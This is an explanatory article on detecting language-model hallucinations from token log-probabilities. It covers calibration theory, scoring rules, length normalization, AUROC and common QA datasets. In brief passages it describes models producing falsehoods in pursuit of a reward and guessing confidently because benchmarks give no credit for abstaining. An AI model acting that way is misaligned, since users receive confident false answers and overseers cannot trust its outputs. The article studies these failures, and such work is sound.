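# Detecting hallucinated answers from a language model's log-probabilities, with and without a source passage

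## Log-probabilities, wrong answers and the two kinds of question answering

A large language model continues the text it receives. Given a question, it usually writes a fluent answer, whether or not the answer is true. Researchers call the false answers hallucinations and have proposed many ways of detecting them. The methods that need the least computation use the probabilities that the model already computes for each token, or piece of text, in the question and answer. If wrong answers tend to be improbable, a low probability can serve as a warning. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of mistake and on whether the question came with a text containing the answer.

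### How a model assigns probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to 1. The software around the model then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

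The answer to the trivia question "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" is Jack Higgins. Suppose for simplicity that each name is one token, and that the model gives "Jack" a probability of 0.6 and "Higgins" a probability of 0.95 after "Jack". The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.57. The same rule applies to answers of any length, but the product shrinks quickly as tokens are added. For a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, it is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, which is awkward to read, and much longer texts give numbers too small for a computer to store.

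Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. Certainty has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 0.5 has one of about −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 has one of about −4.6, so more negative means less likely. The log-probabilities of the hundred tokens add up to about −69. The two tokens of "Jack Higgins" have log-probabilities of −0.51 and −0.05. Their sum, −0.56, is the answer's sequence log-probability, and their mean, −0.28, is its generation log-probability.

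All of these numbers describe a particular string of words rather than the fact it states. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" without being uncertain about which city is the capital. An answer can therefore have a low log-probability just because there are several good ways to word it.

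The question has a log-probability too, and computing it takes almost no extra work, because a single pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the log-probabilities for both. When a model processes a prompt (everything it receives before it starts to answer), it computes probabilities for the next token at every position. If the prompt begins "What causes precipitation to fall", for example, one can look up the probability that the model gave "fall" after "What causes precipitation to". *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) averages these log-probabilities over the prompt, starting from the second token because nothing precedes the first. It treats this average, the prompt log-probability, as a measure of how typical the prompt is of the language the model has learned.

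### Hallucinations, confabulations and confident errors

Papers use "hallucination" to mean different things. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) cites a common definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and notes that the term has since spread to many other failures. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses it for factual errors, reasoning mistakes and inconsistencies. The experiments need a criterion that a script can check, so in practice they count an answer as a hallucination if it fails to match a reference answer. This criterion does not distinguish between getting the date of a battle wrong by a year and inventing the battle.

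Farquhar and colleagues think the broad category of hallucination is unhelpful because it groups errors with different causes. Their example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Given the same instructions, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answers KRAS G12D. They call this kind of error a confabulation, meaning a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, because something irrelevant, such as the random seed, can change it.

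They distinguish this from consistent errors, such as those caused by a common misconception in the training data. They also distinguish it from systematic failures of reasoning and from falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model assigns high probability and gives every time.

The difference should show up in the token probabilities. Suppose the model assigns "C" a probability of 0.55 and "D" 0.40 for the last letter of the sotorasib answer. Whichever letter it writes, that token's log-probability is well below 0 (−0.60 or −0.92). A misconception repeated on thousands of web pages might instead get a probability of 0.97, or a log-probability of −0.03, the same as a well-established fact, and sampling the answer ten more times would not reveal the error. When the model happens to write "C", the answer is correct but just as arbitrary.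 So a low log-probability is at best a sign of instability, which only partly overlaps with error.

Reference answers can't separate confabulations from confident errors, because they show only that an answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues count every wrong answer in their tests, including consistent mistakes, so they describe their scores as a lower bound on how well their method detects confabulations. Most experiments in this field also mix the two kinds of error.

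### Answering from memory and answering from a passage

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) includes the sample question "What causes precipitation to fall?" In open-domain question answering, the model gets only the question and has to produce "gravity" from what it stored in its parameters during training. In extractive question answering, it also gets a paragraph on meteorology, which describes precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity", and has to pick out the word "gravity".

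What counts as an error differs between open-domain and extractive question answering. When the model answers from memory, "wind" is wrong because it is factually incorrect. When the model is given the paragraph, an answer is correct only if the paragraph supports it. "Condensation" is wrong even though the word appears in the paragraph, because the paragraph describes condensation as the way precipitation forms. "Water is denser than air" is true but still wrong as an answer, because nothing in the paragraph supports it. A detector that works by recognizing unfamiliar facts might do well on the open-domain question and badly on the extractive one.

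"Open-domain" question answering has had two meanings. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) used the term for tasks in which a system has to find its evidence in a large body of text instead of receiving it with the question. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) removed the body of text as well and called the task closed-book question answering, after exams that students take from memory. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) and Zhang and colleagues both call this closed-book task "open-domain", and this newer sense is the relevant one for most of the hallucination experiments.

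Retrieval-augmented generation lies between the two settings, because a search system fetches documents that may or may not contain the answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that fetched text helped a great deal on obscure subjects but could mislead large models on popular ones. It also cites earlier work in which models ignored the text and answered from memory.

Five datasets turn up again and again:

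- **TriviaQA**, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has about 95,000 questions by trivia enthusiasts, with evidence documents that the researchers collected afterwards from Wikipedia and the web.
- **NQ-Open** consists of real queries to Google Search. Lee and colleagues made it from an older set, Natural Questions, by keeping only questions with answers of at most five tokens and discarding the document that came with each.
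- **PopQA**, from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has 14,000 questions made by template from Wikidata, a database of facts. It records the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject, so that one can look at obscure subjects separately.
- **SQuAD** has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a stretch of the paragraph.
- **CoQA**, from Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), in *CoQA*, has 127,000 questions in 8,000 conversations about passages. Many, such as a bare "Who?", make sense only after the questions before them.

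You can't tell from a dataset's name which setting an experiment used. Joshi and colleagues built TriviaQA as a test of reading, but Kuhn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both run it without the documents. Goldshtein and colleagues run Natural Questions with its context supplied, so those results belong with the passage experiments, not with results on NQ-Open. Farquhar and colleagues use SQuAD without its passages because, with them, recent models were right too often for anyone to study confabulations. *NanoKnow* (2026) also finds that passages help. It tests a family of small models on both Natural Questions and SQuAD, and accuracy rises sharply when the passage is supplied.

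Some SQuAD questions are ambiguous without their passages, because the crowdworkers wrote them with a paragraph on the screen. For example, "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" doesn't specify which faculty. If a model answers this wrongly from memory, that is weak evidence about what it remembers, and a low log-probability on its answer may reflect the vagueness of the question as much as any gap in its knowledge.

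CoQA is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues call it extractive and describe its answers as short spans copied from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues call it open-book conversational question answering, which seems the safer description. The people who wrote the answers highlighted a span of the passage, then edited it into a natural reply. Reddy and colleagues found that 66.8% of the answers appear in the passage if punctuation and capital letters are ignored. Most of the rest are "yes" or "no". In one story, Jessica is expecting her granddaughter, her daughter and her daughter's husband, and the model has to count them to answer "How many?" with "Three". Results on CoQA are good evidence about answering from a passage, but the model could copy only about two thirds of the answers.

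The lengths of the passage and question also matter if the score is the prompt log-probability. CoQA passages average 271 words and CoQA questions average 5.5, so an average over the whole prompt would depend almost entirely on the passage.

### Correctness labels and AUROC

To test a detector, researchers first label each answer correct or incorrect, and the detector's measured performance depends on the rule they use. The strictest rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. A looser rule measures word overlap. Kuhn and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and accept any answer that scores above 0.3. Zhang and colleagues report results under both rules. Word overlap can reject correct answers when the model writes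 full sentences. "Precipitation falls to Earth because of gravity" shares only one word with the reference "gravity" and scores 0.25 on the usual version of ROUGE-L, so it would count as a hallucination. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues therefore have GPT-4 judge whether the answer means the same as the reference, and they check a sample of its judgments against human ones.

Once the answers are labelled, the usual summary of a detector's performance is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Farquhar and colleagues interpret AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

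Suppose a model has given five answers and the score is the generation log-probability. The three correct answers score −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6, and the two wrong ones score −0.4 and −0.9. The AUROC is the fraction of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The correct answers at −0.1 and −0.3 score higher than both wrong ones, and the one at −0.6 scores higher only than the one at −0.9. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, a perfect detector gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

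AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 10 from all five leaves it at 0.83, so a high AUROC does not show that the score can be read as the probability that an answer is right. AUROC also does not determine a cut-off. In the example, rejecting everything below −0.35 removes both wrong answers but also a correct one. Rejecting everything below −0.7 keeps all the correct answers but also a wrong one. The better choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

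AUROC also does not depend directly on the share of answers that are wrong, which is convenient because that share varies a lot. The largest model that Kuhn and colleagues tested was right on 50.6% of TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of CoQA questions. When few answers are wrong, however, the AUROC estimate is noisy.

### Levels of access

Detectors also differ in what they need from the model. A black-box method needs only the text of the prompt and answer. A gray-box method also needs the token probabilities. A white-box method needs the network's internal values, such as its hidden states (the intermediate results it computes for each token), so in practice users have to run the model on their own machines. Goldshtein and colleagues use these definitions, as does *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026).

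Papers differ on which methods count as white-box. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of detectors, has only two levels and classifies the generating model's uncertainty signals as white-box. The method of Kuhn and colleagues, which samples several answers and adds up the probabilities of those that mean the same, is white-box in that survey but black-box in Goldshtein and colleagues. Classifying methods by their inputs makes more sense. Kuhn and colleagues' method uses token probabilities, whereas a later variant by Farquhar and colleagues doesn't need them because it only counts how often each meaning occurs.

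Log-probability methods are gray-box on the three-level scheme, so they work on a commercial model only if the vendor makes its log-probabilities available. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* describes an option to return the log-probability of each output token. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never offered log-probabilities and that Google's Gemini models stopped offering them with version 3.1 Pro. That left OpenAI's GPT models, tested up to GPT-5.4, as the only one of the three families that still offered them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has withdrawn log-probabilities from its reasoning endpoints, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The two accounts are compatible, since a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes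 getting log-probabilities from those models with the reasoning effort set to "none".

The log-probability of the question is even harder to obtain. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services return log-probabilities for the tokens a model generates but not for text that the user supplies. Work on the question's probability therefore has to rely mainly on models whose weights anyone can download.

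## What theory says an answer's probability can reveal

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, rewards good predictions, whether or not the text is true. The argument that an improbable answer is suspect therefore depends on several conditions. Training has to produce probabilities that match how often things occur in text, and the text has to be mostly right. A model that lacks a fact has to spread its probability over many candidate answers instead of settling on one. The answer's probability also has to reflect its meaning, not just its wording. Theorists have proved parts of this argument under strong assumptions. Other parts remain conjectures, and some of the conditions fail for certain questions.

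### Why training favours calibration

In pretraining, the loss on each token is minus the log-probability that the model gave it. Suppose texts complete a sentence with one name 70% of the time and another name 30% of the time. A model that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. Assigning 0.95 and 0.05 raises the loss to 0.93, and an even split gives 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies, and statisticians call such probabilities calibrated. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days.

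Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining should leave a model roughly calibrated. Their argument concerns all the responses to which the model assigns a probability above some threshold. Let δ be the gap between these responses' share of the model's output and their share of the training text. Suppose their probabilities are all multiplied by a common factor and the distribution is renormalized. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss initially changes at a rate of δ. So whenever δ is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, and training should make that adjustment if the network is flexible enough. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold.

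Minimizing loss should also make a model spread probability across many answers when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its three attempts were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. If the training text doesn't contain the birthday, a model minimizes its expected loss by giving each of the 365 days a probability of about 1/365, a log-probability of −5.9. A famous person's birthday can have a log-probability near 0, so a detector could easily tell the two cases apart.

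Calibration alone does not make a good detector, though. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. Even informative probabilities may not fully separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, and is right 90% and 50% of the time, respectively. Its AUROC is only 0.74, counting ties as half. A tenth of the answers at 0.9 are wrong, and their probability can't distinguish them from the correct ones.

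### Why calibrated models still make things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibration has a cost. Their setting is deliberately simple:

- The training data are *n* documents drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the model generates text without a prompt.
- Each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary claim such as who ate what for lunch, and every factoid in the training data is true.
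- False factoids far outnumber true ones. The ratio of true to false is at most $e^{-s}$.
- Given the training data, all the factoids that do not appear there are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in future text.

Let $g(H)$ be the probability that the model generates a false factoid, and let $\widehat{MF}$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*. Then for any training algorithm, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

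$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}_b(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

Factoids are grouped into *b* bins by the probability the model gives them, and the miscalibration term $\mathrm{Mis}_b$ measures how far those probabilities are from each bin's average in real text. The final two terms are negligible for a large corpus in which falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

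The share of facts that appear only once estimates how much of the next batch of text will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If half the lunch posts state a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of its lunch claims. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times. Without the assumption of equal expected probabilities, the bound depends on the size of the corpus, and *Innovation* (2026) notes that the bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen claims.

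The theorem concerns how often a model errs and leaves open whether its errors can be detected. To show that the bound is nearly tight, Kalai and Vempala construct a model that spreads a total probability of $\widehat{MF}$ evenly over the unseen factoids and the rest evenly over the seen ones. Suppose $\widehat{MF}$ is 0.5, with a million seen factoids and a billion unseen ones. Each seen factoid then has a probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and each unseen one $5 \times 10^{-10}$. This model makes things up about half the time, yet a simple probability cut-off would reject every false claim, along with the few unseen claims that happen to be true. At the other extreme, a model that gives every factoid the same probability is also calibrated, but its probabilities can't be used to separate true factoids from false ones.

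The argument is also limited to answering from memory. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a document it has been given, since one could check the output against the document and filter out mistakes. So the bound gives little guidance for extractive question answering.

Kalai and colleagues extend the analysis to prompts by comparing generation with a classification task, "Is it valid?" Half the examples in this task are valid responses from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier is the language model itself. It accepts a response if the model's probability for it exceeds $1/\min_c |E_c|$, where $E_c$ is the set of wrong responses to prompt *c*. If $V_c$ is the set of valid responses and the training text contains no errors, then for any base model (one that has only been through pretraining)

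$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta,$$

where err is the model's rate of wrong responses, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate and δ is the calibration gap at that threshold.

For arbitrary facts they derive a more concrete bound. Here each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from its candidates and independently of the other questions. There is one way to write each answer, and "I don't know" is also valid. Let sr be the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once among *N* training examples, divided by *N*. With probability at least 99%,

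$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

If 20% of birthday examples are such singletons and the model is calibrated, its error rate is at least 18% with a hundred million examples. With one million examples, the lower bound drops to 8% because the term in *N* is still large.

The classifier in this proof is effectively a log-probability detector, but its task is easier than real detection because it only has to reject random errors. A real detector has to judge the errors that the model actually writes, which tend to be the ones it gives a high probability. Suppose a model gives one wrong birthday a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest thinly over the other dates. Nearly all the wrong dates fall below the threshold of 1/364, but the one the model is most likely to write is far above it. A classifier can therefore do well on "Is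 it valid?" and still miss the model's own mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models still guess after post-training. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always has a better expected score than abstaining. Such grading also removes the incentive for a model to be calibrated. If three candidate answers have chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of being correct, a model scores 0.34 on average by sampling in proportion to those chances and 0.40 by always giving the first. Training on that reward favours putting all the probability on one answer, so the theoretical case for calibration applies only to base models.

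### Calibration over meanings

A model's token probabilities can be calibrated even when its probabilities for facts are not. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask when training on tokens also produces calibration over meanings. Like Kuhn and colleagues, they group a model's possible answers by meaning, and they define semantic confidence as the total probability of the most probable group. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of, say, 70%, the most probable meaning is right 70% of the time.

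Nakkiran and colleagues make an argument similar to the rescaling argument above. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering the probability of every wording of its most probable answer on those questions would reduce its loss. They prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. Because a model writes one token at a time, it needs an estimate of which meaning it will end up expressing to adjust the first token correctly. They prove that the adjustment takes only a small extra circuit if such estimates are available throughout generation. They assume that training finds every easy improvement, which earlier theorems only partly support, so the complete mechanism is a conjecture.

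The theory predicts that a base model should be calibrated when it answers directly, but not when it reasons at length first, because then it can't predict its final answer at the outset. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (a set of difficult factual questions) and two mathematics datasets. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On the mathematics questions, base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

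They also tested the mechanism more directly by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of a model's final answers. They did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics. The add-on worked best for the models that were best calibrated. This is decent evidence for the conjecture, though it comes from one family of models and one dataset. None of the experiments supplied a source passage.

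These results support detectors that sample many answers more directly than detectors that use only one. The probability of a single string is only a lower bound on the probability of its meaning. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and a full sentence with the same meaning 0.15, the meaning has a probability of at least 0.95. A high string probability therefore guarantees a high probability for the meaning, but a low one could mean either that the meaning is improbable or that its probability is split among many wordings. This should be less of a problem for short answers, which leave less room for rewording.

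### From a distribution of answers to one number

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) uses proper scoring rules to justify scoring a single answer. A scoring rule *S* penalizes a probability distribution once the outcome is known, and it is proper if the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty.

Let $p(y \mid x, w)$ be the probability that a model with parameters *w* gives to answer *y* after question *x*. Nobody knows which parameters would reproduce the true distribution, so Aichberger and colleagues average over alternative settings $\tilde w$, weighted by how plausible the training data make them. They define total uncertainty as the average penalty on these alternatives when the given model writes the answer *y′*:

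$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(\cdot \mid x, w)}\big[S(p(\cdot \mid x, \tilde w), y')\big].$$

Adding and subtracting the given model's penalty on its own answers splits this into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[S(p(\cdot \mid x, w), y')\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[S(p(\cdot \mid x, \tilde w), y') - S(p(\cdot \mid x, w), y')\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

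Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in a given model's output. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right parameters. The formulas for both depend on the scoring rule.

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is $-\log p(y')$, and the aleatoric part becomes the entropy of the answer distribution, $-\sum_y p(y \mid x, w) \log p(y \mid x, w)$. Computing this entropy exactly requires going through every possible answer, which is infeasible with vocabularies of over a hundred thousand tokens. Researchers instead sample answers and average their negative log-probabilities.

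Under the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if *y′* is the most probable answer and 1 otherwise. The given model writes its most probable answer, $y^*$, with probability $p(y^* \mid x, w)$, so the aleatoric part is

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x, w).$$

Using $-\log p(y^* \mid x, w)$ instead leaves the ranking of questions unchanged. Finding $y^*$ still requires a search over all answers, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with greedy decoding. The resulting score, G-NLL, is the negative of the greedy answer's sequence log-probability:

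$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_t \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, w).$$

If "Jack Higgins" is the most probable answer and its two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, the zero-one uncertainty is 0.43 and G-NLL is 0.56.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. If the most probable first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, the greedy answer has a probability of 0.30. An answer whose first token has a probability of 0.4 and whose continuation has 0.95 would reach 0.38. In simulations with vocabularies and sequences small enough to search completely, Aichberger and colleagues found that the greedy answer's probability was usually close to the maximum, whereas entropy estimates stayed noisy even with several samples. In their experiments on real models, G-NLL did better on average than the sampling methods they compared it with.

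Two questions can have different entropies but the same zero-one uncertainty. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.5 on both questions. On the first, the other 0.5 goes to a single alternative, and on the second it is split evenly among fifty. The entropies are 0.69 and 2.65 nats, but the zero-one uncertainty is 0.5 for both. If the probabilities are calibrated, the chance that the most likely answer is wrong is also 0.5 for both, so the zero-one measure seems more relevant to deciding whether to trust that answer.

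The derivation justifies using the sum of the token log-probabilities, not the mean. The two can rank answers differently. A two-token answer averaging −0.28 per token has a sum of −0.56, while a ten-token answer averaging −0.10 has a sum of −1.0, so the longer answer has the higher mean but the lower sum. Aichberger and colleagues regard dividing by length as a heuristic that makes the approximation worse. The derivation therefore doesn't justify the generation log-probability, the mean that many experiments use.

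G-NLL also drops the epistemic term, because estimating it would mean considering many alternative versions of a model with billions of parameters. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong date, while other parameter settings that fit the training data equally well give different dates the highest probability. The aleatoric uncertainty is only 0.03, but the epistemic uncertainty is close to 0.97. A detector that uses only one model's probabilities would miss this error.

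Kalai and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" for knowledge that is absent from the training data, such as an unrecorded birthday. But if a model without that knowledge spreads its guesses over 365 dates, the spread is aleatoric uncertainty under Aichberger and colleagues' formula. Even if log-probabilities measure only aleatoric uncertainty in this sense, they can still reflect missing knowledge.

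G-NLL also doesn't account for meaning. Aichberger and colleagues describe a version based on the most probable meaning. This version equals one minus Nakkiran and colleagues' semantic confidence, but it requires several sampled answers, so it lacks the main advantage of the single-answer score.

### Where probability and truth come apart

Grouping answers by meaning does not solve the problem that arises when a question has several correct answers. Asked to name a moon of Jupiter, a model might give Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto a probability of 0.25 each. All four are correct, but they differ in meaning, so grouping does not combine their probabilities. Whichever one the model names has a log-probability of −1.39, the same as a blind guess among four candidates. Trivia datasets with a single reference answer mostly hide this problem. Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows for several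 valid responses, but its lower bound gets weaker as the number of valid responses grows.

Falsehoods in the training text are a more serious problem. Kalai and Vempala, like Kalai and colleagues, assume error-free training data and note that the mistakes in real data should only lead to more errors. This simplification is reasonable for a lower bound on the error rate, but much less so for a detector. If 80% of the pages that discuss a question repeat a myth, a model calibrated to those pages gives the myth a probability of 0.8 and the truth at most 0.2, and a log-probability detector would flag the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, from the scope of their theory for the related reason that its questions are not a representative sample of the training distribution.

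The epistemic term would not help detect a myth either. Every parameter setting that fits the same text well would assign a high probability to the same wrong answer, so even an exact calculation would give a low total uncertainty. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the model's own distribution.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector whose outside information is an endless list of true statements. The detector can check which statements a language model produces, and eventually has to decide whether the model ever produces a false one. It knows that the set of true statements is one of a countable collection of candidates. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a given collection exactly when a learner could identify the right candidate from true statements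 alone, which is impossible for most collections. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, detection is possible for every countable collection.

The theorem's model doesn't include probabilities, and its detector has to judge a language model as a whole rather than individual answers. The theorem therefore neither supports nor rules out likelihood scores. The closest practical parallel is choosing a cut-off for those scores. Computing an answer's log-probability requires no labels, but someone still has to label some answers as right or wrong to learn which values are suspicious.

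## Scores computed from a single answer

Detectors that use a single answer differ mainly in how they combine its token probabilities.

### Sums, means and minimums

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to token $t$ of the answer, given the question and all earlier tokens, and let $T$ be the number of tokens. The sequence log-probability is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t.$$

The total log-probability of an answer is high only when the model leaves little probability for any other string. An extra token can never raise the total, so a long answer can score badly even if the model puts all its probability on answers that state the same fact.

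The generation log-probability divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t.$$

The mean token log-probability is higher when an answer's tokens are easier to predict on average. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of minus this mean. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2 at any answer length. Lower perplexity corresponds to a higher mean, so both scores rank answers in the same order and have the same AUROC.

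Both suffer from dilution, since one very low-probability token can have little effect on the score when there are many high-probability ones. Averaging the probabilities themselves, as *CoT-UQ* (2025) does for one of its baselines, makes this worse. Tokens at 0.99 and 0.01 have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, whereas the exponential of their mean log-probability is 0.10.

The lowest token log-probability, $\min_t \log p_t$, avoids dilution by using only the least probable token. One wrong word can make an answer false, and a model may assign high probability to everything in "born on 9 March 1941" except the year. But the least probable token may just be an unusual choice of wording, and long answers nearly always contain one. If each token independently has a 2% chance of falling below some cut-off, the chance that an answer contains such a token is 18% for ten tokens and 87% for a hundred.

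Suppose the tokens of answer A have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and those of answer B have 0.7 and 0.7.

| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | −0.84 | −0.71 | B |
| Generation log-probability | −0.28 | −0.36 | A |
| Perplexity | 1.32 | 1.43 | A |
| Lowest token log-probability | −0.51 | −0.36 | B |

The model gives string A a probability of 43% and string B a probability of 49%, so the sum favours B. The mean favours A because A's tokens were easier to predict on average. Researchers disagree on the empirical question of which score tracks correctness better.

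### The dispute over dividing by length

The reason for dividing the sum by the number of tokens is that the sum is biased against longer answers, as Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) note in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*. This bias is unfair when the extra tokens involve only a choice of words. If a model knows a fact but picks between two equally likely wordings at three points in the sentence, those choices alone lower the sum by 2.08, the same amount as for a one-in-eight guess.

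Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens makes most sense when the candidates are fixed in advance and scored on the same input. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) studies classification, where a model chooses among labels with different numbers of tokens. Its method replaces the product of each label's token probabilities with their geometric mean, then corrects for how probable the label is when the input is empty or meaningless.

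Aichberger and colleagues' derivation, however, supports only the sum. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) build on the divided score in *MARS* but acknowledge that it no longer corresponds to a probability distribution.

In an example from Bakman and colleagues, a tokenizer may split "Shakespeare" into "Shake" and "speare", and the second piece is almost certain once the model has written the first. If the two pieces have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.99, their mean log-probability is −0.46, which is higher than the −0.51 of a one-token name with a probability of 0.6. The sum, −0.93, correctly ranks the two-piece name as the less probable answer. The mean similarly overrates an answer that repeats the question.

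Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured both biases in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarization and grade-school mathematics, with 2,000 examples from each dataset, and fitted a straight line to each uncertainty score against output length. On German-to-English translation, the slope was 0.45 for the summed score and −0.08 for perplexity. The sum therefore makes long outputs look too uncertain, while dividing by length overcorrects and makes them look slightly too certain. Translation quality depended little on length, so neither trend reflected a real difference in quality.

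To correct for this, they subtract the fitted line and keep the remainder. If quality also varies with length, they fit a second line to labelled examples and add that trend back. They evaluate each score by how much average quality rises when they discard the most uncertain outputs, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On translation, with quality measured by COMET, the correction raised the summed score's result on this scale by 0.09 and perplexity's by 0.05. On the mathematics problems, it raised perplexity's result by 0.09 but did not improve the summed score's.

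The likely reason is that longer solutions to those problems were wrong more often, and the sum already gives longer solutions lower scores. *TokUR* (2025) supports this explanation. On three sets of mathematics problems, dividing the log-likelihood by length lowered its AUROC, and a baseline that used only solution length did well.

For factual questions, the evidence leans towards the sum, though less clearly than the theory would suggest. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 scores on question-answering datasets. Aichberger and colleagues' summed score was among the best three 37.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% each for perplexity and the lowest token log-probability. But answer length alone was among the best three 31% of the time, so some of the sum's advantage may come from length. And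 when Aichberger and colleagues estimated entropy from ten sampled answers, dividing by length raised its average AUROC from 0.677 to 0.689.

The sum therefore seems the better default for short factual answers, where most tokens are part of the fact, and for problems where long answers tend to be wrong. The mean makes sense when the length depends on something unrelated to correctness, such as the source sentence in translation. Even then, a length correction fitted to data does better than dividing by the length.

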